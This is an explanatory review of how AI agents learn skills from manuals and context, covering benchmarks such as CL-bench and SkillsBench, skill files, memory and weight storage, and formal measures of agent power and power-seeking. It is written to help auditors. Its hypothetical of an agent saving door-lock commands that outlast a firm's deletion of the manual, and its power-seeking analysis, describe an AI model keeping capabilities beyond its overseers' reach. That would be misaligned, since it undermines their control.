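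Tencent also evaluates its own models on the benchmark it built. In *Hy3 preview*, the page introducing one of its later models, the company says it built the benchmark from its own business scenarios and reports "solid gains" in context learning. Dou and colleagues say they finished the CL-bench data only after the release of HY 2.0, the Tencent model they tested, which rules out leakage into that model but not into models Tencent trained afterwards.

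### A manual for delivery drones

One task uses the manual for an invented drone-delivery system called SkyNet Logistics. The manual lists functions for logging in, navigating, handling cargo and complying with safety rules. The model must turn operators' requests into programs using only these functions. It must also refuse any unsafe request and offer a compliant alternative.

An operator asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 with drone D-998 in gusting wind. The operator also tells the model to skip the safety checks with a function called `force_launch_override()`, which doesn't exist. To answer correctly, the model has to do the following:

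1. It has to notice that the manual contains no such function and refuse to use it.
2. It has to write a safe program for the delivery instead.
3. The program has to call `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the manual makes mandatory for a legal flight.
4. The program has to contain the details of this delivery, including the drone's number and its destination.

Gemini 3 Pro refused to use the invented function and wrote an alternative program. But the program left out the airspace request, even though the model's explanation mentioned a related error code. The model also never filled in D-998 or Sector 4. It met only two of the four rubrics, so it scored zero on the task.

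Only part of this failure involves learning the manual. Checking whether a function appears in a document is a look-up, and the model could surely copy a drone's number from a request into a program before it read anything. The airspace request better tests whether the model learned the manual, because it had to apply a rule from one part while carrying out a procedure from another.

The zero is also a poor guide to what the model could do with a drone. An employer needs the airspace request, but someone worried about the agent's power wants to know whether the program could make a drone take off without it. A benchmark that measures good work can rate an agent as incapable when it would do the job, but badly or illegally.

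### What partial credit would show

A long list of requirements makes a perfect answer unlikely even for a good model. Suppose a task has 17 rubrics and the model meets each with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the task is

P(solved) = p¹⁷

The model solves 42% of such tasks if p is 95%, and 24% if p is 92%, which is about GPT-5.1's score. By this simple calculation, a model with a 24% solve rate would still be doing very good work.

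Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists May 2026 scores for GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. In a basic agent set-up, the model solved 14% of the tasks and met 54.5% of the rubrics. If it had met rubrics independently at that rate, it would have solved about one task in 30,000. So the rubrics it met must be concentrated in certain tasks, with some tasks entirely right and others mostly wrong. If the 54.5% is an average over tasks, the failed answers met just under half of their rubrics on average, so few of them can have missed only one rubric.

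Wizwand's best set-up for the same model managed the context differently, and it solved 26% and met 63.4%. Those figures may come from a small sample, since all six solve rates on the page are even whole numbers, as they would be with only 50 tasks. Still, they suggest that the program around a model can matter as much as the choice of model.

Dou and colleagues have no human baseline, so it is hard to say whether 23.7% is a bad score. The experts who wrote the material can't take the test fairly, and people from outside the field may lack the background to follow it. Dou and colleagues suggest giving novices a fixed time to study the material. Until someone does this, the scores can't show that models learn from documents less well than people do. A human expert who answered correctly but forgot to state the units would also get zero.

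### Inferring a law from data

Models did worst in the category of discovery and simulation, where the average solve rate was just under 12%, about six points below the rest. In this category, the model has to find a pattern in data or work out how a simulated environment behaves, while in the other three it applies rules given in the context. Dou and colleagues conclude that induction, or inferring a rule from cases, is harder for models than deduction.

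Competing explanations for the low average in this category are hard to rule out, because its tasks are very different from one another. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall average of 23.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%. The low average comes from tasks based on observational data, where GPT-5.1 solved 16.8%, and from simulated environments, where most models scored below 11%. Prompts in this category are also the longest, at 16,700 tokens on average compared with 8,300 to 12,200 in the others, and models did worse on long prompts throughout the benchmark.

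Another complication is that new data can follow a familiar law, as in the electron task from the observational data. The table gives the electron's position at regular intervals. Its z coordinate grows by the same amount each time while x and y trace a curve, so the field must point along z. In the first interval, the electron moves about 0.51 times as far sideways as it does along the field, which corresponds to an angle of 27.0° with the field. The law behind the data is in standard physics textbooks, so the model only had to recognize it and fit one number. GPT-5.2 calculated the angle correctly but failed the task because it didn't justify its assumption about the field's direction or give the units of the positions.

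Scores vary just as much on tasks with stated rules. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved applying laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%, but most scored below 15% on new mathematical systems. Models also did much better at applying regulations than at giving legal advice, by more than 25 points in one case. Dou and colleagues point out that a model can look up the right provision in regulations, as in a reference manual, but to give advice it must identify the relevant parties, evaluate the evidence and reason from legal principles. As in the experiments with Kalamang and labelled bank messages, models did better when they could find a relevant passage than when they had to work without one.

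### Errors and length

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and one answer could have several. In 55% to 66% of them, the model ignored something relevant in the context, and in 60% to 66% it used something from the context incorrectly. Better models ignored less but misused the context almost as often as weaker ones. In 33% to 46% of the failed answers, the model broke a formatting instruction. Because the types overlap, these figures don't show how many answers failed on format alone, but some of the measured gap clearly reflects how well models follow instructions more than how well they learn.

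Most models solved about 25–35% of tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of context, but only 5–10% of those with more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 scored highest on these longer tasks, at 16.2%. All the prompts fitted easily in the models' context windows, so the window limit didn't cause the drop. Length itself might not have caused it either, since a longer manual usually has more rules and more ways for them to interact. Padding a short manual with irrelevant pages would test whether length alone lowers the score.

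Longer reasoning helped only slightly. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 21.2% to 23.7%, and the largest gain for any model was 5.7 points.

### Everyday records and pictures

*CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion test released in April, replaces manuals and statutes with group chats, personal notes, bank statements and exercise logs. It has 405 tasks and uses the same strict scoring rule. The best of ten models, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of them, and the average was 13.8%. Without the context, GPT-5.4 solved 1.7%.

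The everyday tasks are probably harder than those in the original CL-bench. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model in both sets of results, scored 13.2% on the original test and 9.5% on this one. GPT-5.4's lower score therefore doesn't mean that models got worse, even though GPT-5.4 is newer than every model in the original results.

This test can also be scored with partial credit. GPT-5.4 met at least 60% of the rubrics on about 77% of the tasks, so most of its answers were at least partly right, though relatively few were complete. In one task, it had to use four months of bank statements to find the largest recurring drain on someone's money. It correctly named convenience stores, but got the monthly totals wrong and misclassified cash withdrawals.

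On a sample of 50 tasks, models given more tries were more likely to succeed at least once but much less likely to succeed every time. The share of tasks that GPT-5.4 solved on every try had dropped substantially by the fourth. Many of these successes don't count as capabilities if a capability is something an agent can do reliably, but they might still worry an auditor if the agent can try as often as it likes.

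Length mattered less here than in the original benchmark. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 did best on contexts of more than 32,000 tokens, solving 23.1% of tasks. Formatting errors were also rarer, and by far the most common error was misusing the context. In group chats, models often confused people's roles. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed that the woman who had set up a work channel was its senior member, although a colleague made the final decisions.

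These tasks are realistic, but most of them test whether a model can assemble scattered facts. For example, a model that works out the date of a book club dinner from a long chat learns a new fact by using reading skills it already had. The results therefore provide less evidence about acquired skills than the tests with manuals and invented rules do.

*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, builds that distinction into its 3,443 tasks, which combine text with maps, charts and scanned pages and are divided into three levels. At the lowest level, a model only has to find evidence, such as a route on a metro map. At the middle level, it applies a familiar method to new facts. For example, one task asks for a company's return on equity, which is the product of its profit margin, asset turnover and ratio of assets to equity. The formula is standard, but the figures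 are scattered through a financial report. At the top level, the model has to learn something new, such as a rule system or the conclusion that a recent medical paper's evidence supports.

The best overall score among six models was 0.2847 out of 1. The score combines several scoring methods, so it isn't comparable with a CL-bench solve rate. One model came first at the lowest and highest levels and another came first at the middle level, which suggests that applying new facts and learning new rules are partly separate abilities. But only about a fifth of the tasks are clearly at the top level. Wei and colleagues also used one of the six models, Qwen3.5-Plus, to filter out tasks with shortcuts.

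### Encoding a structure without being able to use it

CL-bench can show that a model misused its context, but not whether the model failed to take in the material or took it in and couldn't apply it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two failures by looking inside the network.

Researchers placed unrelated words, such as "city" and "wing", on the squares of a grid and took a random walk across it, writing down the word on each square they reached. The model saw only this list and had to infer which words were neighbours. Its training was no help because the researchers had assigned the words to squares at random. They used grids of 16 and 25 squares. They also used straight lines of 16 and 25 positions, for which they listed pairs of adjacent words instead of taking a walk.

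To find out whether a model had formed a map, they compared its internal numbers for each word, using a measure called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average of the network's internal numbers for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. The formula gives neighbours' share of the total squared distance between words. In a grid of 16 squares, 24 of the 120 pairs are neighbours, so the value would be about 0.2 if the numbers had nothing to do with the grid. Lower values mean neighbouring words have moved closer together. In four open models (three versions of Google's Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2), the value generally fell as the walk went on, and the internal numbers came to resemble the grid.

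The models still had trouble using this structure. They reliably continued the walk with a neighbouring word when it was part of their own unfinished reply. Performance dropped sharply when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, even though only a short stretch of text separated the walk from the answer. The internal map was just as good in both cases.

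In a second task, the model had to use the map to work out a hidden rule. After the walk, it saw about ten examples of the rule and had to apply it to another word. For example, the rule "go two squares down" took "city" to "wing". Open models did poorly, reaching about 40% at best on the smaller grid. For a rule of one square down, that is barely better than the 33% a model could get by picking any word that had appeared next to the one it was given.

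GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash all reason at length before answering. They did much better than the open models on straight lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Removing the written reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse but sometimes made Flash considerably better. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

The models had trouble because they lacked a usable map of the words' positions, not because they couldn't learn the rule. When Lepori and colleagues listed each word with its coordinates, both Gemini models were almost perfect, and some open models scored above 75% on the smaller grid. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, the Gemini models usually, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. The researchers counted such an answer as correct even if it put the words in the wrong places.

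The models may also have formed less of a map than the measurements suggest. A network that only blended each word with the words around it would also bring neighbours closer together, without representing directions such as "down". Lepori and colleagues describe the models' representations as largely "inert", meaning that researchers can detect the structure but the model doesn't use it for the task. In either case, an auditor who found a building's layout encoded in an agent's internal numbers could not conclude that the agent could find its way around.

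The experiment with coordinates also bears on how useful a document is to an agent. A long enough walk contains enough information to reconstruct the grid, except for which way up it is, and the examples of the rule can show that. Yet models failed with the walk and succeeded with the list. An agent might therefore be unable to operate door locks using a year of raw lock records but able to do so using a two-page manual, even if every rule in the manual could be worked out from the records.

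## Agents at work: skills written down, kept and reused

If an agent works out the commands for a firm's door locks from a manual on the firm's drive and saves them in a file, it can load the file in a later session and open the door, even if the firm has since removed the manual. Whether a skill outlasts the session therefore depends on whether it is stored, and in what form.

### Where an agent can keep a skill

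The simplest method is to keep the whole transcript and continue the same session. This loses nothing, but it takes a lot of memory and reduces output. As a model reads, it computes keys and values for every token and stores them in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. According to *Cartridges*, a Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes for one context of 128,000 tokens. Lengthening the context from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens cuts the peak output of a much smaller Llama model on one graphics processor by a factor of 77.

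Many agents therefore keep less. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two programming agents, automatically condense older parts of a long conversation, which developers call compaction. Other systems keep notes. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested three such systems: a notepad that the model updates at each turn; Mem0, which extracts memories and fetches the ten most relevant at each step; and ACE, which revises a "playbook" after every job.

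A skill file is more like a manual. It is a text file named SKILL.md that contains a name, a short description and instructions, and its folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. Anthropic published the format in October 2025, and Codex and other agents now load it too. The agent at first sees only the name and description of each skill (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Skill∞*). It loads the instructions if they seem useful for the task, and opens the other documents as needed. Among some 767,000 public skills that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected for *SkillsBench*, the median instruction file had only about 1,200 tokens.

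A developer can also train a compact replacement for the text or train the text into the model's weights. The table compares what each form allows in principle, though access rules vary by product.

| Form | What it stores | Who can read it | Copying and deleting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Everything the agent read and wrote | Anyone with the log | Easy | Memory and computing for every later answer |
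| Notes | Selected facts and lessons | Anyone with access to the store | Easy, one entry at a time | Extra work to write and find notes, and whatever they leave out |
| Skill file | Instructions, often with scripts | Anyone with the folder | Easy, but copies may exist elsewhere | Writing it; few tokens until the agent loads it |
| Trained cache | Numbers that stand in for a long text | Nobody directly | One file, which works only with its own model | A training run for each text |
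| Weights | Changes spread through the model | Nobody directly | Copied with the model; removal means restoring older weights or retraining | A training run and a separate version of the model |

A firm that wants to remove a skill from an agent may have to check everywhere the skill is written down, because deleting the manual leaves the agent's notes about it in place.

### Whether agents improve with experience

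Asawa and colleagues tested whether agents improve as they do a series of related jobs. Their benchmark (unrelated to Dou and colleagues' similarly named CL-bench) has 301 problems in six sequences, which include fixing faults in one code base, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The problems in each sequence share a hidden structure that the agent can discover only by working on them.

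In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The designers gave the tables and columns obscure names and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

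A strong model might do well on all 40 questions without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system both with its history and with a fresh start before every problem, and calculated a normalized gain:

gain = (reward with history − reward without it) / (maximum reward − reward without it)

Suppose an agent with a budget of 15 queries uses 12 without its history and 9 with it. Its saving rises from 20% of the budget to 40%. If the maximum saving is 100%, it has gained 20 of a possible 80 percentage points, or 25%. The best systems averaged about that much over the six sequences.

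The figures below come from the public leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* as of mid-October 2026. All except the cost are percentages. The reward column compares every system with the same baseline, GPT-5.4 without history, while the gain column compares each system with itself.

| What the system keeps | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6 | 24.1 | $30 |
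| Whole transcript | GPT-5.4 | 18.9 | 18.9 | $18 |
| Compacted transcript (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 24.1 | $39 |
| Whole transcript | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.3 | 19.5 | $50 |
| Retrieved memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 14.8 | 22.4 | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 18.2 | $32 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 10.4 | 15.6 | $14 |
| Playbook (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 7.7 | $63 |
| Compacted transcript (Codex) | GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 12.0 | $27 |

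Plain in-context learning, which just keeps the transcript, came first, as it had in the June paper. But the leaderboard ranks systems by reward, and the order by gain is less clear. Claude Code tied for first by gain, and GPT-5.4 gained slightly more with Mem0 (20.2 ± 5.9) than with its whole transcript (20.1 ± 9.1). Mem0 still earned less reward because it started from a lower baseline. With margins of error this wide, the results are only weak evidence that a transcript beats every kind of memory, though they are good evidence that ACE was a poor use of money.

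The longest sequence has only 120 problems, and a transcript might lose its advantage in longer ones, once the history no longer fits in the context window. The leaderboard also had no entries for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, though Snorkel AI listed both on other benchmarks.

The top-ranked system learned most clearly in sales forecasting and in a radio-monitoring sequence, where it had to remember transmitters that were temporarily silent. It learned little from poker, the code base or a series of medical studies. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often stuck to an early mistake even after feedback showed it was wrong, and that memory systems added false generalizations and outdated beliefs. Sonnet's notepad was best at carrying knowledge over when conditions changed, but worse than the transcript at taking in new information.

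Much of what the agents learned was probably factual. An agent that discovers that electronics prices are in cents already knew how to write a database query, so it hasn't learned a new skill in the strong sense. The poker and forecasting sequences come closer to teaching one, since the agent has to work out a strategy or a pattern of growth, but the benchmark doesn't score facts and procedures separately.

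*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 600 levels and gives an agent one chance to revise a failed answer after diagnostic feedback. It usefully separates changes to a model's weights from changes to the stored state around the model. But a better second answer may only mean that the agent corrected a particular mistake, so it is weaker evidence of learning than a better first answer to a new problem.

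### Skill files from people and from models

In SkillsBench, the main controlled comparison of skill files, Li and colleagues gave agents 87 tasks in fields such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity, with and without skill files that people had selected. Reviewers rejected files that contained answers to the tasks, and a program checked the agents' work. Across 18 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that connects a model to its files and tools), the average pass rate was 33.9% without skill files and 50.5% with them.

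Agents improved far more on some tasks. On one intrusion-detection task, they never succeeded without the skill files and passed 81.5% of the time with them. But agents did worse on 13 of the 87 tasks when they had skill files, sometimes because the procedure in the file was more elaborate than the task needed.

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skill files before starting each task. The table gives pass rates in percent.

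| Agent | No skill files | Files curated by people | Files the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 61.2 | 34.9 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 66.5 | 35.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.5 |

All three agents would have done better without writing skill files. Li and colleagues read the agents' logs and found that some never opened the files they had written, some spent too much effort on writing and too little on the task, and some followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier edition of the benchmark, which used different tasks and agents.

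These results are weak evidence about whether agents can record what they learn from experience, because the agents had no experience to record. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, each agent wrote its files after seeing the task and used them immediately. It could therefore write down only what it already believed and could have applied without the files.

Agents that revise their skill files after trying them do much better. In Tao and colleagues' system, an agent studies the records of failed attempts, drafts up to four new versions of a skill file in total, and submits each to an independent reviewer. The agent's procedure for doing this is itself a skill file, which it had earlier improved in the same way. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7% with the resulting files and 56.4% with human-curated files. Without the earlier improvement to the procedure, it passed 55.9%.

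The comparison somewhat favors the agent, which had scored attempts to learn from, while the people wrote their files independently of the benchmark. A person who could study the same failures might also write a better file. But the comparison shows that the poor results for self-written files depended on how the agents wrote them.

Short files also seem to work better than long ones. In SkillsBench, compact files raised pass rates by 19.0 points and files of standard length by 21.5, while comprehensive documentation raised them by only 0.7. The figures come from different tasks, so the tasks with long documentation may have been harder to help with. Still, this fits the Kalamang experiments, where a few relevant sentences helped more than many pages of explanation.

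### Turning a document into a skill file

An agent with a manual needs to extract its procedures, which is a different job from writing down what it already knows. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, had models write skill files from the unfamiliar manuals, rule systems and data in CL-bench. Their method, Ctx2Skill, needs neither human help nor the benchmark's answers:

1. One copy of the model, the challenger, reads the context and writes five practice tasks with marking criteria.
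2. Another copy, the reasoner, attempts the tasks using the context and its current skill file.
3. GPT-5.1 marks each answer as a pass or a fail.
4. Further copies study the failures and revise the reasoner's skill file. They also study the successes and revise the challenger's instructions, so that later tasks are harder.
5. After five rounds, the program retests all five versions of the reasoner's file on the hardest failures and easiest successes, and keeps the version with the highest product of the two success rates.

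Multiplying the two rates favours balanced files. If a model solves 60% of the hard tasks and 60% of the easy ones with a file, the file scores 0.36. A file with rates of 90% and 30% scores 0.27, although the two would tie if the program added the rates. Balance matters because the practice tasks become increasingly strange and the files become too specialized. GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% of the benchmark's tasks with files from the first round, 14.7% with files from the fifth, and 16.5% with the versions that the program selected.

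| Model | Context only | With a file written in one attempt | With a Ctx2Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 22.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 19.1% | 21.4% |

Even files written in one attempt helped slightly here, unlike in SkillsBench. The models had a document to draw on, and the file was already in the prompt, so they couldn't overlook it.

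The full context also stayed in the prompt, so the skill files added no new information. They helped by putting the information in a more usable form, as the list of coordinates did in Lepori and colleagues' grid experiment. Because the context was never removed, the results don't show that a file could replace its source, as the agent with the door locks would need it to if the manual disappeared. GPT-5.1 graded both the practice tasks and the final answers, so the files may partly reflect what that model scores highly.

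Files written by one model also helped the other. GPT-4.1's score rose to 16.1% with files written by GPT-5.1, nearly as high as with its own. GPT-5.1 reached only 23.1% with files written by GPT-4.1. A weaker agent can therefore benefit from a stronger one's notes with only a copy of the file.

### What a working agent's score mixes together

Tests on working agents can show things that a test with a document pasted into the prompt can't, such as whether an agent opens the right file unprompted, discards outdated notes, and saves more effort by keeping notes than it spends maintaining them. But these tests make it harder to tell what the model has learned.

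Tools are one reason. Li and colleagues found that the most helpful skill files often contained scripts with tested settings. An agent can complete a task by running such a script without learning the method, much as someone can use a calculator without knowing long division. The harness matters too. With the same skill files, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8% of tasks in Google's own harness and 52.8% in another.

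An agent may also fail because it doesn't find the right file. Li and colleagues report that this was seldom the main problem in SkillsBench, where each task came with its own skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) first let agents choose which files to load, then added irrelevant files from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially even though the right files were still available. An auditor who saw such a failure might wrongly conclude that the agent couldn't learn the skill.

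An agent can also learn from feedback. If it reads a manual, fails three times and then succeeds, it may have learned more from the error messages than from the manual. To separate the two effects, a tester could give another copy of the agent the same error messages without the manual.

Human edits are the hardest influence to trace, because people correct an agent's notes and rewrite its instructions as they work. Even the "curated" skill files in SkillsBench may not be purely human work. Li and colleagues checked that people had written the task instructions, but contributors could take skill files from public repositories, where models may have written some of the text. The researchers also did not compare the skill files with irrelevant text of the same length, and they acknowledge that some of the gain could come from the extra context.

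### From the context towards the weights

*Cartridges* describes how to train a small KV cache, called a cartridge, to replace the much larger one that a model would compute from a long text, without changing the model's weights. The model first writes questions and answers about short passages from the text. Training then adjusts the cache until the model's predictions with the cache match its predictions with the passage in its context.

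They first tried training the cache to predict the text itself. With this cache, the model could reproduce the document almost perfectly but answered other kinds of questions badly. An agent could therefore store a whole manual in this form without being able to apply it.

The Kalamang test used a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a window of 128,000 tokens, far too small for the grammar's 484,000-token source text. The model's translations into English scored 11.0 chrF points higher with a cartridge trained on the whole book than with the book's first 130,000 tokens in context. The cartridge did about as well as a 60,000-token version of the book that people had cut down to the relevant parts.

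Training a cartridge for that model took about half an hour on eight high-end graphics processors, which is worthwhile only if users ask many questions about the same text. On average across the tests, cartridges used 38.6 times less memory than the full text. Users can also combine cartridges without further training. A model given cartridges for two companies' annual reports answered questions that required both reports.

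Storing the book separately also protected the model's other abilities. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell only from 54.7% to 54.3% as the researchers enlarged the cartridge. When they used LoRA to put the book into added weights instead, accuracy fell to 45.3%.

*SIEVE* puts the material into the model's weights. The method splits a text into separate rules or facts and generates practice questions from them. The model answers each question with only the relevant rules or facts in its prompt, then trains to give the same answer without them. The method can start with three example questions and generate thousands more.

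With an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model and about 50,000 tokens of Kalamang material, the *SIEVE* researchers measured these scores for translation into English, with no book in the prompt:

| Where the material was | chrF |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 15.9 |
| In a cartridge | 19.1 |
| In the weights, through SIEVE | 24.5 |

The paper is inconsistent about how SIEVE compares with having the book in the prompt. In one passage SIEVE can match it, but in another both methods fall short. The cartridge score also comes from the SIEVE researchers' own implementation of that rival method, on a different model from the one used in the original cartridge work.

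SIEVE did better on a test with 30 shop discount rules, where the trained model calculated prices more accurately without the rules in its prompt than the original model did with them. But Llama 3.1 8B got only 4.5% of the prices right with the rules in its prompt, and 3.4% after training. The model learns from its own answers, so it can learn little from a text that it can't use in context.

In *InfiniteICL*, Cao, Cai and Lam (2025) tried to make a model retain a skill it had learned from examples in its prompt. They gave Llama 3 8B a prompt with 300 examples of questions or requests sorted into categories. The labels were arbitrary numbers, so the model couldn't have known the mapping beforehand. They then trained the model on its own answers about the examples and left only the last tenth of the examples in the prompt. The model kept 98% of its accuracy, compared with 42% to 82% when it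 had the same last tenth but no training. Llama 3 8B is old and small, and the contexts were under 8,000 tokens, but the experiment is fairly direct evidence that a mapping learned in context can outlast the examples it was learned from.

A model can thus use the Kalamang book through its prompt, a cartridge or its weights, which makes the skill harder to classify by where it is stored. An auditor who tested all three versions with an empty context and no cartridge would find the skill only in the version with retrained weights.

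## What formal measures of power register when an agent reads a manual

If an auditor could measure an agent's power directly, from what the agent can bring about, it would matter less whether a skill is stored in a prompt, a cartridge or a set of weights. Researchers have proposed several formulas for this, which differ in how much the agent is assumed to know. Some give the same number before and after the agent reads a manual.

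A small example shows the differences. A workshop has a locked door with a keypad, and one of eight codes opens it. Behind the door are eight labelled rooms. The agent enters a code and then picks a room, and it gets only one attempt. If the code is wrong, the agent stays outside whichever room it picks. A manual gives the right code. (A door code is a fact and not a skill in the strong sense, but the formulas deal only with actions and outcomes, so they would treat eight possible command languages in the same way.)

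### Measures that assume perfect play

The oldest of these measures comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, a paper from 2005. An agent's empowerment is the most information that its actions can carry into what it later senses:

𝔈 = max over p(a) of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

A is the agent's sequence of actions, and S is the state it senses afterwards. The probability of choosing sequence a is p(a), the probability that a leads to state s is p(s|a), and the overall probability of s is p(s). The sum I(A; S) is the mutual information, the average number of bits someone would learn about S from knowing A. The maximum is taken over all possible choices of p(a). *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, points out that an agent seeking empowerment would not follow the p(a) that reaches this maximum.

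When each action always has the same result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. The workshop allows 64 combinations of code and room, but they lead to only nine results: eight rooms and the outside. Empowerment over the two choices is therefore log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. To reach that figure, an agent would have to produce all nine results equally often, which means entering the right code eight times out of nine, and it couldn't do this without the manual. But p(s|a) describes how the door works, not what the agent knows about it, so empowerment is 3.17 bits with or without the manual.

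The figure does depend on the agent's senses. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as a measure of the options "available and visible" to an organism. If all eight rooms looked the same, the agent could tell only whether it was inside or outside, and its empowerment would be 1 bit. It would also be 1 bit if the calculation covered only the first choice, after which the agent is either inside or outside.

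Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object that this choice of how far to look ahead is arbitrary. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it with a quantity they call POWER:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state. A reward function R represents a goal by giving every state a number. D is a probability distribution over possible goals, and E_R is the average over them. V*_R(s, γ) is the largest total reward that any policy, or rule for choosing actions, could collect from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts compared with the step before. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

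Suppose each goal assigns independent random values between 0 and 1 to the eight rooms and the outside. The agent stays wherever it ends up, and γ is close to 1. The best policy goes to the most valuable of the nine places, whose value averages 0.9. POWER is therefore 0.9, again with or without the manual, because for every goal some policy happens to enter the right code, and the formula uses that policy.

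Turner and colleagues were aware of this problem. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, they point out, but it seems wrong to conclude that a person has the power to win. In an appendix, they replace the best possible policy with pol(R, γ), which is roughly the best policy the agent knows for goal R:

POWER^pol_D(s, γ) = E[lim (1 − γ*) V_R^pol(s′, γ*)], as γ* approaches γ

In this version, s′ is the state after the agent's first action, and V_R^pol is the reward that the known policy would collect from there. Turner and colleagues give the example of an environment with five final places, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. If the places have random values between 0 and 1, the agent scores 0.5 while it acts at random, 0.75 once it can reach three of them and 0.83 once it can reach all five. They conclude that an agent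 with limited knowledge gains power by learning about its environment.

In the workshop, this version does register the manual. Without the manual, an agent gets in one time in eight and then takes the best of eight rooms, which is worth 8/9 on average. The other seven times, it stays outside, which is worth 1/2. Its score is (1/8 × 8/9) + (7/8 × 1/2), or about 0.55. After reading the manual, it scores 0.9.

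### Treating the code as unknown

Empowerment can also register the manual if the calculation treats the code as unknown. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives a formula for an agent's general empowerment, which averages over possible states of the world:

p(s|a) = Σ p(s|a, w) p(w)

The paper uses w for the state of the world. In the workshop, w can be the code that opens the door, and p(w) the agent's belief about it. Before the agent reads the manual, each code has a probability of 1/8, so the door opens one time in eight whichever code the agent enters, and its choice of code carries no information. Its choice of room carries 3 bits, but only when the door opens, so its empowerment is 3/8, or 0.375 bits. After reading, one code has a probability of 1, and empowerment is 3.17 bits.

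This calculation supposes that the agent either has the code or doesn't. If the manual is on a shelf by the door, the agent has a third action, reading it first. Its empowerment then depends on whether the definition lets it choose later actions based on what it reads. Klyubin and colleagues' original definition fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, so the agent can't use anything it reads along the way, and its empowerment stays at 0.375 bits until it has finished reading. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. Under that version, if the agent can read the page and then enter the code on it, its empowerment is at least 3.17 bits while the manual is still on the shelf.

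The two versions therefore differ on when the agent's power rises. This happens when the agent reads the manual if its actions are fixed in advance, but if its actions can respond to what it reads, it happens when someone makes the manual available, and reading adds little. The second version seems better for setting permissions, since a firm can control what it puts on a shared drive more easily than what the agent opens. But it requires the auditor to know what is on the drive and whether the agent could understand it. An agent that couldn't read would get the same score, because the maximum includes policies it could never carry out.

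### When a penalty charges for reading

A developer can also build these quantities into training. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, wanted to limit the damage when a designer gives an agent the wrong goal. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a list of auxiliary goals and penalizes any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

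PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could eventually collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. ∅ means doing nothing for one step. R is the reward for the agent's actual job, R_AUP is the reward after the penalty, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The experiments used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, a default λ of 0.67, and a discount factor γ of 0.996.

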